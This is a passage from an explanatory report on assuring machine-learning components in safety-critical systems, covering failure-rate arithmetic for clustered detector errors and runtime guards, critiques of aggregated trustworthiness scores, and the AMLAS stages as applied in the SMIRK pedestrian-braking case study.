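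A small doubt about a strong reliability claim can also greatly raise the estimated chance of failure. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, developed a formal way to reason from an expert's partial belief. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the remaining 1% covers, in the worst case, a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be about 1%, a thousand times the limit the expert was 99% sure of.

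The conservative method also requires many more miles when deaths occur. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a case with 43 deaths, about the number expected over 5 billion miles from a fleet 20% safer than human drivers. The conservative method required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. Its least favourable prior placed the engineers' belief at an extremely low death rate, at which 43 deaths would be almost impossible, so the deaths counted as strong evidence for the higher rate.

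All these calculations assume that the test conditions match those of real use and that the system does not change. After a software update, engineers need a reason to think the old evidence still applies, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for some road testing of every version.

This is the clearest theoretical argument for measuring early, because evidence from requirements, data checks and component tests can justify the starting confidence, though it is uncertain how much. Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all of its n past projects. With no other knowledge, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2), or 92% after ten projects. A "success" here means a product that actually met its target, and few developers could prove that of even one past product. Most therefore could not claim the 92%, even though it appears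 to be enough for the table above. ML components also have a short record.

### From wrong frames to dangerous events

Developers usually report a detector's errors per image, while safety targets limit dangerous events per hour. A detector that processes 10 frames a second handles 36,000 an hour. If it misses a pedestrian in 0.1% of them, it makes 36 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, the aviation target would allow only one error in 36 trillion frames.

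A single missed frame lasts a tenth of a second and rarely matters. Suppose instead that harm requires five misses in a row, and that a pedestrian is always in view. If the errors are independent, the probability that five given frames are all wrong is 0.001⁵, or one in a million billion. With 36,000 places an hour where such a run could start, the hazard rate is:

36,000 × 0.001⁵ = 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

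This is about 28 times better than the aviation target. Now suppose that 1% of the misses persist, meaning that each of these begins a run of at least five. The hazard rate becomes:

36 × 0.01 = 0.36 per hour

The detector still has 99.9% accuracy, but a dangerous run now occurs about every three hours. The rate is ten billion times as high, and the only change is in how the errors cluster. Other assumptions about clustering give results in between or worse:

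| How misses are related | Dangerous runs per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.2 million years |
| After a miss, a 10% chance that the next frame is also a miss | 0.003 | 13 days |
| 1% of misses begin a run of five or more | 0.36 | 2.8 hours |
| After a miss, a 50% chance that the next frame is also a miss | 1.1 | 53 minutes |

Independence is the least realistic of the four. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so a detector that makes an error on the first will probably repeat it on the second. Bloomfield and Rushby use the Tempe crash as an example of a persistent error, because Uber's software never classed the woman as a pedestrian.

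On a real road, no pedestrian is in view most of the time, and a driver or a second sensor may catch some of the misses. Both factors would lower every rate in the table, but the gap between independent and clustered errors would remain very large. The system in this example would meet the aviation target only if fewer than one miss in 36 billion persisted. At 36 misses an hour, showing this would take about 3 billion hours of testing, the same as under the zero-failure bound.

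### Adding a guard

A guarded architecture puts a second system beside the component to check its outputs and step in if they look unsafe. The guard can be a runtime monitor that rejects doubtful outputs, or a separate system that can act by itself, as Volvo's automatic braking could have done in Tempe if it had been switched on. An accident then requires both to fail:

Hazard rate = component's failure rate × probability that the guard fails, given that the component has failed

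If the component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses one in 1,000 of these failures, the hazard rate is one per million hours. The guard's miss rate has to be measured on cases in which the component failed. A guard may do well on ordinary data and badly on those cases, because fog or a dirty lens can make both systems fail at once. If the guard also fails in 5% of the component's failures because of such common causes, the hazard rate rises to about one per 20,000 hours.

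To show with 95% confidence that the guard misses fewer than one in 1,000 failures, testers need to see it catch about 3,000 component failures without missing any. Waiting for these failures to happen on the road would take 3 million hours, as long as testing the whole system directly against a target of one failure per million hours. A guard therefore saves test time only if testers can provoke failures faster than they occur naturally, or if engineers have some other reason to trust it.

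The guard's simplicity can provide that reason, because engineers may be able to verify a small program with a clear specification completely, which they cannot do for a neural network. A guard with no faults never fails, so it cannot fail alongside the component. Engineers can therefore estimate how often both fail by multiplying the component's failure rate by the probability that the guard has any relevant fault. This estimate is cautious, since a faulty guard will still catch some failures, and engineers can make it without knowing how the two systems' failures overlap. But verification shows only that the guard does what its specification requires, and the guard will not cover a hazard that the specification leaves out.

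### Whether to rely on the guard or the component

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue from what they call a dependability perspective that engineers should understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely. They say this is not feasible for machine learning, so designers should trust the ML component as little as possible and surround it with layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional enough to assure in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast this "safe use of AI" with attempts to build "safe AI", which they think usually provide little credible assurance. The arithmetic supports their view for the strictest targets, because no feasible test could show that a detector alone meets those targets.

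Their approach works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Planning a route through traffic is hard, for example, but a short conventional program can check whether the planned path stays a safe distance from every known obstacle.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* that an autonomous vehicle acts on a model of its surroundings, which an ML perception system builds and whose accuracy nobody can assure. The path checker relies on this model, so if perception misses a pedestrian, it will approve a path that hits them. No short program can recognise pedestrians, so Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may also need machine learning. Both systems may then tend to fail on the same inputs. Giving the guard a different kind of sensor should help, since lidar, for example, does not depend on daylight. However, Bloomfield,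 Fletcher and colleagues warn against assuming that failures are independent and recommend using experimental data on how they coincide where possible.

A guard can brake for any solid object ahead without identifying it. But it may then brake for something harmless, such as a drifting plastic bag, and hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Uber added its one-second braking delay because of concerns like these. A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually stop, and an aircraft approaching a runway can usually climb away and try again, but a surgical navigation system that shuts down halfway through an operation may leave the surgeon with no good option.

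Others therefore want evidence about the component itself. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, in *The Safety of Autonomy*, argue that established safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. If no simple guard exists, safety depends on the component, even if nobody can fully assure it. A more reliable component also needs its guard less often. Halving the component's failure rate halves the hazard rate, as long as the guard catches the same share of the remaining failures.

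The main objection to this view is that nobody can reliably convert evidence about data, accuracy and robustness into a rate of dangerous failures. In the frame example, the same 99.9% accuracy was compatible with hazard rates that differed by a factor of ten billion, so a developer could improve accuracy for years without learning the actual rate.

The hazard formula includes both the component and the guard, so a developer has reason to work on both. Bloomfield and Rushby seem right that showing a system meets a very strict target takes more than evidence about the model. Their critics have the stronger argument about perception, where the guard may be no easier to assure than the component it checks.

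Early tests can rule out bad designs with little data, even though they cannot prove that a good one meets a strict target. If 1% of a detector's misses persist, a sample of 300 misses has about a 95% chance of including at least one persistent miss. At 36 misses an hour, testers would need only about eight hours of suitable recordings to get that sample, and they could collect them before the detector controls a car. They would have to record how long each miss lasts, because an accuracy score does not include that information.

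## Turning trustworthiness into scores

A detector's accuracy and the length of its misses are only two of the things a developer can measure before release. Others include gaps in the training data, the effect of blurred images and how well engineers can explain an error. If one design is more accurate and another copes better with blur, the team needs some way to choose between them. The 2023 Confiance.ai paper proposes combining all the measures into one score, using multi-criteria decision aiding, a family of methods for comparing options that differ in several respects. The team works in four steps:

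1. Build a tree of attributes for the intended use.
2. Attach a metric to each leaf of the tree.
3. Convert every metric to a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Combine the results, branch by branch, into a total.

### The tree of attributes

The root of the tree is overall trustworthiness, and each level below it divides an attribute into narrower ones until they are specific enough to assess. In 2023, Mattioli and colleagues used four main branches: technology, interaction with people, ethics, and outside parties such as auditors and certifiers. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, a 2024 paper by a second Confiance.ai group (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues), described six: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control.

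No arrangement is obviously correct. Explainability could belong under ethics or interaction, for example, and the 2023 group says it placed such attributes arbitrarily. Yet where an attribute is placed can affect the total score. If four branches count equally, and so do the leaves within each branch, a leaf contributes 12.5% of the total on a branch with two leaves and 2.5% on a branch with ten.

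The intended use determines which attributes belong in the tree. Awadid and colleagues say that a team can assess these attributes only if it has clearly defined the operational design domain, and that many prototype developers leave the domain vague or equate it with whatever the training data cover. Equating the two hides gaps in the data. If a team has only daytime images and defines the domain to match, the assessment omits night driving even if customers will drive at night.

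### Metrics for the leaves

Data completeness is the share of entries that are present:

Completeness = [γ(d₁) + γ(d₂) + … + γ(d_N)] / N

Here N is the number of entries, and γ is 0 for a missing entry and 1 for any other. If 1,000 images should each have a distance label and 40 labels are missing, completeness is 960/1,000, or 0.96. The metric can detect only missing entries, so a dataset with every label filled in but no images taken at night still scores 1.

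Timeliness measures how much of its useful life a piece of data has left:

Timeliness = [max(1 − age / shelf life, 0)]^s

Experts choose the shelf life and the exponent s, which controls how quickly the score falls. A street map that is 6 months old and has a shelf life of 24 months scores 0.75 if s is 1 and about 0.56 if s is 2. The 2023 paper prints the formula without the zero, so a four-year-old map with the same shelf life would get a perfect score when s is 2, because (1 − 2)² = 1.

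Local robustness means that small changes to an input x do not change the output of the model M:

For every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ δ, M(x′) = M(x)

The distance d measures how much the input has changed, and δ is the largest change the team considers. For example, suppose a toy detector reports a pedestrian whenever a contrast reading is at least 0.50. At a reading of 0.58, the detector is robust for δ = 0.05, because every reading from 0.53 to 0.63 gives the same answer, but not for δ = 0.10, because the reading could fall to 0.48.

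Each input either meets the condition or does not. To get a score, a team could report the share of test images that meet it, such as 870 out of 1,000, or 0.87. Real images can vary in too many ways to test them all, so testing can find a violation but usually can't rule one out. The condition also does not require the answer to be right, so a detector that never reports a pedestrian meets it on every image.

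Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) both compare a system's answers with the truth. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross the road and a detector reports 60 of them, with no false alarms. Its precision is 60/60, or 1, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.6. The 2023 paper's mistaken description of precision would lead a reader to conclude that the detector had missed nobody, when it missed 40 people. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.75.

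Explainability has no comparable formula. Mattioli and colleagues call it a qualitative attribute with no agreed scale, so people have to judge how good the explanations are.

### One scale for everything

On the common scale, 0 means that the attribute is absent and 1 means that it fully satisfies the stakeholders. The raw metric can't serve as this score, because a recall of 0.9 may be excellent for sorting parcels but unacceptable for braking. The team therefore needs a function that converts each metric into a degree of satisfaction. For braking, the function might convert a recall of 0.9 to a score of 0, 0.99 to 0.5 and 0.999 to 1.

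Mattioli and colleagues recommend building these functions with a technique called MACBETH. Stakeholders compare pairs of performance levels and say in words how much more attractive one is than the other, and the method converts their answers into numbers.

A metric scaled to the range from 0 to 1 can still depend on the choice of unit, as the paper's formula for data correctness shows. The formula is 1 / (1 + distance), where the distance is the gap between the recorded value and the true one. If a label places a pedestrian two metres from the true position, the score is 0.33 when the team works in metres and 0.998 when it works in kilometres. Somebody still has to decide how bad a two-metre error is.

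### Combining the scores

The simplest total score is a weighted sum. If one design scores 0.9 on accuracy and 0.3 on robustness, and another scores 0.6 on both, equal weights give both designs a total of 0.6. The first design's high accuracy fully makes up for its poor robustness, which is hard to defend if the component will control a car's brakes in fog.

Mattioli and colleagues suggest a Choquet integral instead, which assigns a weight to every combination of attributes as well as to each attribute alone. For two attributes, it works like this:

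Total = lower score × weight of both together + (higher score − lower score) × weight of the higher-scoring attribute alone

Stakeholders who see little value in accuracy or robustness without the other might give each a weight of 0.2 alone and the pair a weight of 1.

| Accuracy | Robustness | Equal-weight sum | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 |
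| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

The choice of method also affects what a designer would fix first. For the uneven design, raising either attribute by 0.1 increases the weighted sum by 0.05, so the designer might as well make the cheaper improvement. With the Choquet integral, raising accuracy by 0.1 adds 0.02, while raising robustness by 0.1 adds 0.08. For the balanced design, the Choquet integral increases by 0.02 if one attribute improves by 0.1 and by 0.1 if both do, so the designer should work on them together.

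Stakeholders can also express the opposite preference, that either of two sensors is good enough by itself. If they give each sensor alone a weight of 0.8, for example, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 produce a total of 0.78.

This flexibility requires many more judgments. A weighted sum of six attributes needs five independent weights, because the sixth follows from the others. A full Choquet integral needs 62, one for every group of attributes except the empty group and the complete one. Few stakeholders could make 62 consistent judgments, but simplified versions that consider only single attributes and pairs need 20. In 2023, the Confiance.ai group described its aggregation step as work in progress.

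### Tropical algebra and a contest for weld inspectors

A year later, *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI* (Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) proposed another way to combine scores and applied it to the robustness, uncertainty and monitoring (RUM) of ML components.

Tropical algebra redefines addition and multiplication. In its min-plus form, "adding" two numbers means taking the smaller one, and "multiplying" them means ordinary addition, so 3 "plus" 5 is 3, and 3 "times" 5 is 8. According to *Tropical Geometry for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Maragos, 2024), French mathematicians chose the name in honour of their Brazilian colleague Imre Simon.

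Taking the minimum is attractive for safety because no strength can make up for a weakness. The two designs above would get 0.3 and 0.6. But a minimum ignores everything except the weakest attribute, so a design with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 would tie with one that scored 0.3 on both. A designer could therefore improve accuracy without raising the overall score if another attribute was weaker.

The later paper *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) presents a set of trust metrics for the whole life of a component, "many of them being of non-aggregative nature", which suggests less interest in a single total. However, Confiance.ai's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*, last updated in July 2025, describes a contest whose organisers ranked weld-inspection components by a single total.

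The contest used a weighted average of six attributes: performance (weight 0.3), robustness (0.25), detection of unusable images (0.2), uncertainty (0.15), generalisation to new types of weld (0.05) and handling of gradual changes in the images (0.05). Part of the performance score came from a table of costs for each possible decision:

| Weld | Component rejects it | Component accepts it | Component answers "unknown" |
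|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

The protocol penalizes a missed defect 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. With the protocol's penalties, a component should accept a weld only if the chance of a defect is below about 0.7%. It should answer "unknown" if the chance is between 0.7% and about 41%, and reject the weld if it is higher. The penalties are probably the most useful part of the protocol, because they make explicit how much worse one error is than another, and a welding engineer can dispute them.

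### The European Defence Agency's list

The European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group includes defence ministries, companies and research institutes. Its *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) lists 45 properties of trustworthy AI but does not combine them into a single score. Developers link each risk to one or more properties and use the metrics for those properties to judge whether a countermeasure has worked. They start before the critical design review, when the design can still change, and use the same properties again in later trials.

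This seems a sensible way to use metrics, but the list has large gaps. In the annex that defines the properties, the TAID Working Group gives "None" as the metric for 14 of the 45, including predictability, usability and observability. Every entry under "Safety Properties" also lacks a metric, although some, such as national sovereignty, have little to do with safety in the engineering sense. Dependability and reliability, which matter more for safety, appear under another heading and do have metrics.

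For several of the other metrics, such as accountability, the entry only cites related research. Availability, one of the few metrics with a formula, is the mean time to failure divided by the sum of the mean time to failure and the mean time to recovery. A system that on average runs for 95 hours before failing and takes 5 hours to restore is available 95% of the time.

The defence group and Confiance.ai also use the same words for different things:

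| Attribute | Confiance.ai | Defence working group |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of entries that are not missing | Whether the data cover the operational design domain |
| Timeliness | Remaining shelf life of the data | Delay between an event and the data about it |
| Robustness | Same output after a small change to the input | Same level of performance in any circumstances |
| Explainability | No agreed scale | How well the explanation answers a fixed set of questions |

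A dataset without night images could score 1 for completeness under the first definition and fail under the second. The defence group's definition is more useful for safety but harder to apply, because it requires knowing what full coverage would look like. A buyer comparing two suppliers' "completeness" scores should therefore ask for the formulas first.

### What goes into a total, and what it hides

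In strict metrology, measuring a property means comparing it with a reference quantity of the same kind, such as a standard kilogram. No reference unit of trustworthiness exists. Delaborde (2022), of the French national metrology laboratory, wrote that trust includes many aspects that nobody can measure in themselves, but still planned an overall score and pilot tests. The plan is consistent with that view if the score is a structured judgment and not a measurement. In that case, a component that scores 0.8 is not twice as trustworthy as one that scores 0.4, and two teams' scores are comparable only if the teams made the same choices in producing them.

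The weights are among those choices, and they can determine which component scores higher. Suppose one component scores 0.95 on accuracy and 0.5 on robustness, while another scores 0.7 on both. If accuracy has 60% of the weight, the first scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.70. If robustness has 60%, the second does, 0.70 to 0.68. No test could show which weights are right, because they express what people care about, and a driver and a pedestrian in front of the car might reasonably disagree about that.

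A component can also get a high total despite a dangerous weakness. In the weld contest, generalisation to new types of weld has a weight of 0.05, so a component with zero on generalisation and perfect scores on everything else would get 95 out of 100. The organisers' hypothetical "very good" component, with an error rate of about 1% or less, gets 95 to 99. A factory could therefore introduce a new type of weld while relying on a highly rated component that had failed every test of generalisation. In practice, such a component would probably lose points elsewhere too, but the formula does not guarantee it.

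Multiplying ratings instead of adding them can still hide a severe fault. The Lamarr Institute's *The FRIES Trust Score* describes a trust score adapted from failure mode and effects analysis. This engineering method rates each possible fault from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings. In the original method, a rare but deadly fault rated 2, 10 and 2 gets 40 points, the same as a common nuisance rated 5, 2 and 4.

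Even metrics that look objective can depend on human judgment. In the weld contest, the organisers decided by eye how much blur a component should tolerate. They also tested shifts of up to 20 pixels regardless of image size, which is about 1% of the width of their larger images and 2% of the width of the smaller ones.

Scores that rely on users' opinions may also reflect how a system presents itself. *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023) describes a test of a nine-item scorecard called MAST. Participants wrote a report using one of two versions of a support tool, one designed to score high on the scorecard and the other to score low. Those with the high-scoring version found the tool more credible and less risky, and the average score across all nine items predicted users' ratings. But those participants did not work significantly faster or write significantly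 better reports, and if anything the other group did slightly better. The scorecard may therefore measure users' trust better than it measures how much the tool helps them.

### Better metrics without better reliability

Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, studied how reliability metrics relate to one another. They tested more than 500 image classifiers on three tasks: recognising animals, detecting cancer in tissue samples and identifying land use from satellites. Each model got five scores from 0 to 1, which the researchers averaged into a "holistic reliability" score:

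- accuracy on data like the training data
- the share of that accuracy that remains when conditions change, such as at a new hospital
- the share that remains when an attacker makes small, deliberate changes to the images
- calibration, meaning how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- the ability to detect images unlike anything in the training data

Most pairs of scores were only weakly related. R², the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line relationship with the other, was usually below 0.2. A model's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how well it would handle an attack or an unfamiliar image.

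The researchers explained the policy lesson in *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Most changes to training improved only one metric at a time, so such changes may also fail to improve properties that nobody measured, including performance in real use. CSET concluded that a single test for reliability would be a mistake. The defence working group took its five reliability metrics from this article.

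The argument is weaker for changes that improved several metrics at once, especially starting from a model already trained on a large general dataset, because such changes might well improve unmeasured properties too. The study shows that developers can't assume better metrics will reduce failures. It doesn't show that better metrics fail to reduce them, because it used existing datasets and did not follow any model into service.

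An average can even reward a worse model. Corso and colleagues calculate both robustness scores as ratios to ordinary accuracy, in order to separate robustness from accuracy. The following hypothetical models show the side effect, with one type of changed conditions for simplicity:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy in changed conditions | 72% | 72% |
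| Accuracy under attack | 36% | 36% |
| Accuracy score | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 72/90 = 0.80 | 72/80 = 0.90 |
| Robustness to attack | 36/90 = 0.40 | 36/80 = 0.45 |
| Sum of these three scores | 2.10 | 2.15 |

Model B is less accurate on ordinary images and no more accurate on the others. But if the two models have the same calibration and detection scores, Model B's average over all five scores is 0.01 higher. A developer who chose by the average would pick the wrong model, a mistake they would avoid by looking at the three accuracy figures.

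Developers can also raise the overall average with temperature scaling, a common technique that adjusts a model's confidence without changing its predictions. If it cuts the average calibration error from 0.10 to 0.02, the calibration score rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and the overall average rises by about 0.03. This helps if another part of the system uses the confidence to decide when to hand over to a person, but if nothing uses it, the component behaves exactly as before.

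Even then, good calibration may not be enough. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. Researchers at Princeton found a version of this problem in AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Recent models had become better calibrated, but they had not consistently improved at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

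The finding comes from a larger project, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which tested 14 models on 12 metrics and found that overall reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy. A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews, questioned how the project combined the metrics into one number. The researchers acknowledge in *New Paper* that their choice of metrics was partly subjective, but say that they fixed the list before running the experiments. This is a good precaution for anyone building a score, because it prevents the results from influencing the choice of metrics.

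### Minimum thresholds and separate scores

One reply from defenders of scoring is to set a minimum for each attribute before calculating any total. With a minimum of 0.5, the design that scored 0.9 and 0.3 would fail however the team weighted its scores. Choosing the minimum is difficult. Corso and colleagues set none because acceptable failure rates differ so much between uses such as aviation and medicine. A team would have to derive the minimum from the harm it wants to prevent, and the harm a detector causes depends on how its errors cluster as well as on its accuracy.

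Another response is to report the attributes separately. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for systems of AI agents, keeps eight components of confidence separate because combining them into a single value could hide a weak component. It also attaches an expiry date to trust judgments, which would be useful for any score. In the defence working group's example, an enemy covers missile batteries with vegetation overnight. A detector that found them reliably the day before may now miss them, although its recorded scores have not changed.

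Even if scores can't certify safety, they can also help a team find weaknesses. Awadid and colleagues say more directly than the 2023 paper did that measurement can reveal problems before they become critical, so that developers can correct them and improve the design. The UK's National Physical Laboratory has a similar aim. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which developers use metrics to find and correct problems at any stage.

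The tree of metrics is more useful than the total score for deciding what to fix. An engineer who sees a low score can trace it down the tree to the metric responsible, such as performance on blurred images, and then collect more blurred images or improve the camera. But the tree can only reveal problems that its metrics detect. Epic's first sepsis model had a good AUROC in the company's own tests partly because of how Epic had defined sepsis, and no weighting of the metrics would have corrected that.

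These replies convincingly defend measuring attributes, but they leave fewer uses for the total score. A team can still reasonably use it to choose between designs that have all passed their minimums, where a poor choice of weights is less likely to be dangerous. Even then, the team should check whether other plausible weights would change which design scores highest.

### No check against later failures

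Experiments on single metrics are more common, but no published study appears to have tested whether components with a higher total trust score later fail less often. The weld contest's organisers checked their ranking on invented components, such as one that made 1% errors and one that always answered "unknown", and used the same examples to adjust the weights. This checked that the formula ranked components as they intended, but it could not show that the ranking predicts failures in a factory. The MAST study came closer, because it compared a total score with people's performance at a task, and it found no significant benefit.

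A proper test would score many components before release, fix the weights, and then count failures per hour or per case in use. The FDA's recall records could supply some of the failures, but its public summaries contain too little detail about the makers' tests for researchers to calculate comparable scores. Developers also tend not to release components that score badly, which would leave few low scorers to compare. Running the low scorers in silent mode would allow the comparison without exposing anyone to their errors. The researchers would also need to check that the weighted total predicted failures better than accuracy alone.

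## Demonstration projects: assurance from the first design stage

A score's usefulness depends on what it measures, and engineers decide much of that before they have a model to test. Several groups have published this early work on a component, so a reader can trace a requirement from the hazard behind it to the final test and see whether anything the team found along the way changed the design.

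### What each stage produces

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divided the work into six stages that run alongside development and end in a safety case for the component. Before the first stage, safety engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and describe the conditions in which it will operate. The six stages then build on that analysis:

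| Stage | What the team produces | What sends the team back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the system's hazards, design and operating conditions | Later analysis of the model's outputs finds a new way to fail, which reopens the hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets for performance and robustness | Expert review or simulation shows that a component could meet the targets and still be unsafe |
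| 3. Data | Data requirements, three separate datasets and a record of how the team made them | The data have a gap that the team cannot justify |
| 4. Training | Candidate models, test results and a record of design decisions | No candidate meets the targets, so the team revisits the data or the targets |
| 5. Verification | Results of independent tests and, in some cases, mathematical proofs | A test or an attempted proof finds a violation, so the team revisits the training, the data or the targets |
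| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system, monitoring plans and a log of expected errors | The system fails a scenario, or an assumption about its hardware or surroundings turns out to be wrong |

One of the York examples is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The first stage requires the component to identify people on or near the crossing in their correct positions from 50 metres away. This requirement can't be tested until "correct" is defined, so the second stage sets numerical thresholds. The component must detect people with at least 93% accuracy and place them within five pixels of their true position, whatever their pose.

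A team can find gaps at the data stage, before it trains a model. Suppose a component has to recognise 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Counting the images for each combination may show that the team has none of, say, a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. The team must then collect such images or explain why the gap is acceptable.

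Developers train models on the first of the three datasets and compare candidates on the second. Other people assemble the third, the verification data, to make the model fail in realistic ways. Developers never see this data, because if they knew which images defeated a model, they could correct its results on those images without fixing the underlying weakness.

Deployment includes checking the team's assumptions while the system runs. If the team assumed that a car would drive in daylight, for example, the car should measure the light and hand control back to the driver when it gets too dark.

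Aviation has a similar process called learning assurance, which EASA defines as the planned work that gives adequate confidence that a team has found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Conventional aviation development follows a V, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through tests of increasingly large parts of the system. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains that EASA adds a second V for data management, training and checks on the model, which makes a W.

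Two of EASA's objectives go beyond the York examples. Applicants must quantify how much worse the model could perform on new data than on the data they tested it on. They must also show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. Aviation usually checks how thorough testing is by measuring the share of the code that the tests exercise. This measure is of little help for a neural network, because a single input can exercise every neuron.

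### SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system in a simulator

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six York stages to an emergency braking system and published the software, data and safety case. When radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares the image with the training data and rejects it if it is too unfamiliar. If the image is accepted, the system brakes at full power.

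The hazard analysis identified two dangers. The system might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something harmless ("ghost braking"), which is slightly less severe, but the driver cannot intervene.

To make a complete safety case feasible, the team chose very easy operating conditions: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the two-year project produced 34 pieces of evidence.

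All the images came from a driving simulator. The team ran eight human figures through 616 scenarios each, varying their speed, direction and distance, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones. It then split the figures between the datasets:

- The development data had a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes, a woman in business casual clothes and a cylinder.
- The internal test data had a woman in casual clothes, a man in business casual clothes, a sphere and a cone.
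- The verification data had a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid.

Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model ran the verification. These are the results on its images:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
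| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections. About half were pyramids, and the rest were children it had outlined poorly, errors that would not have caused ghost braking. The anomaly check, which the team had planned from the start, rejected all the shapes and brought the false detection rate well below the limit.

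### What the anomaly check cost

The check also rejected real people, which raised the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. That was still less than half the limit, and Borg and colleagues concluded that the component met every requirement.

Their own figures do not quite support this. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image runs, the component misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. That allows failures in 1% of runs, but the results table allows 3%. The measured failure rate of 2.3% therefore meets the limit in the table but not the written requirement. This measure comes closest to detecting persistent misses, which can matter far more than the average miss rate.

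The average also does not show that 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses were of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data. All the extra misses occurred within 50 metres, where he appears in roughly 30,700 images. The check therefore made the component miss him in about 8% of those images, over the 7% limit. With the check in place, the component missed children in only 0.81% of images at that range, although Borg and colleagues describe children as the most troublesome group.

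The check probably failed to recognise people in work clothes because it had learned what people look like from three figures in ordinary clothes. Once the check rejects an object, the system ignores that object for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection could prevent the system from braking at all.

Tests of the whole system did not reveal this. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a person 20 metres away ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and had hardly slowed when it hit them. Both collisions counted as passes because the test required only that the car start to brake. Only four of the 25 scenarios featured the construction worker. If the check rejected him 8% of the time, the system would pass all four of four independent trials about 72% of the time.

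### What early checks changed

Several findings did change SMIRK before the final tests:

- Reviewers of the requirements document noticed that it did not cover pedestrians' size or appearance, and the team added both.
- Early experiments showed that the detector could not tell people from simple shapes unless its training data included some, so the team added images of cylinders.
- The anomaly check worked poorly on whole images because the background swamped the object. The team gave it only the part of the image around the detected object.
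- The check was also unreliable at very close range, so the team switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

In all these examples, measurement guided redesign before anyone could have been hurt. They are weaker evidence for starting at the first stage, because the team built a prototype before its formal hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues say the prototype sped up the later safety work. The requirement on appearance is also a caution, because the team wrote it early and the construction worker still caused trouble.

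### Collision avoidance in the air

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. At regular intervals it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. It looks up the advice in tables of more than 2 GB, which are too large for older aircraft computers. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), researchers proposed replacing the tables with 45 neural networks totalling about 3 MB. The system switches between networks according to its previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height.

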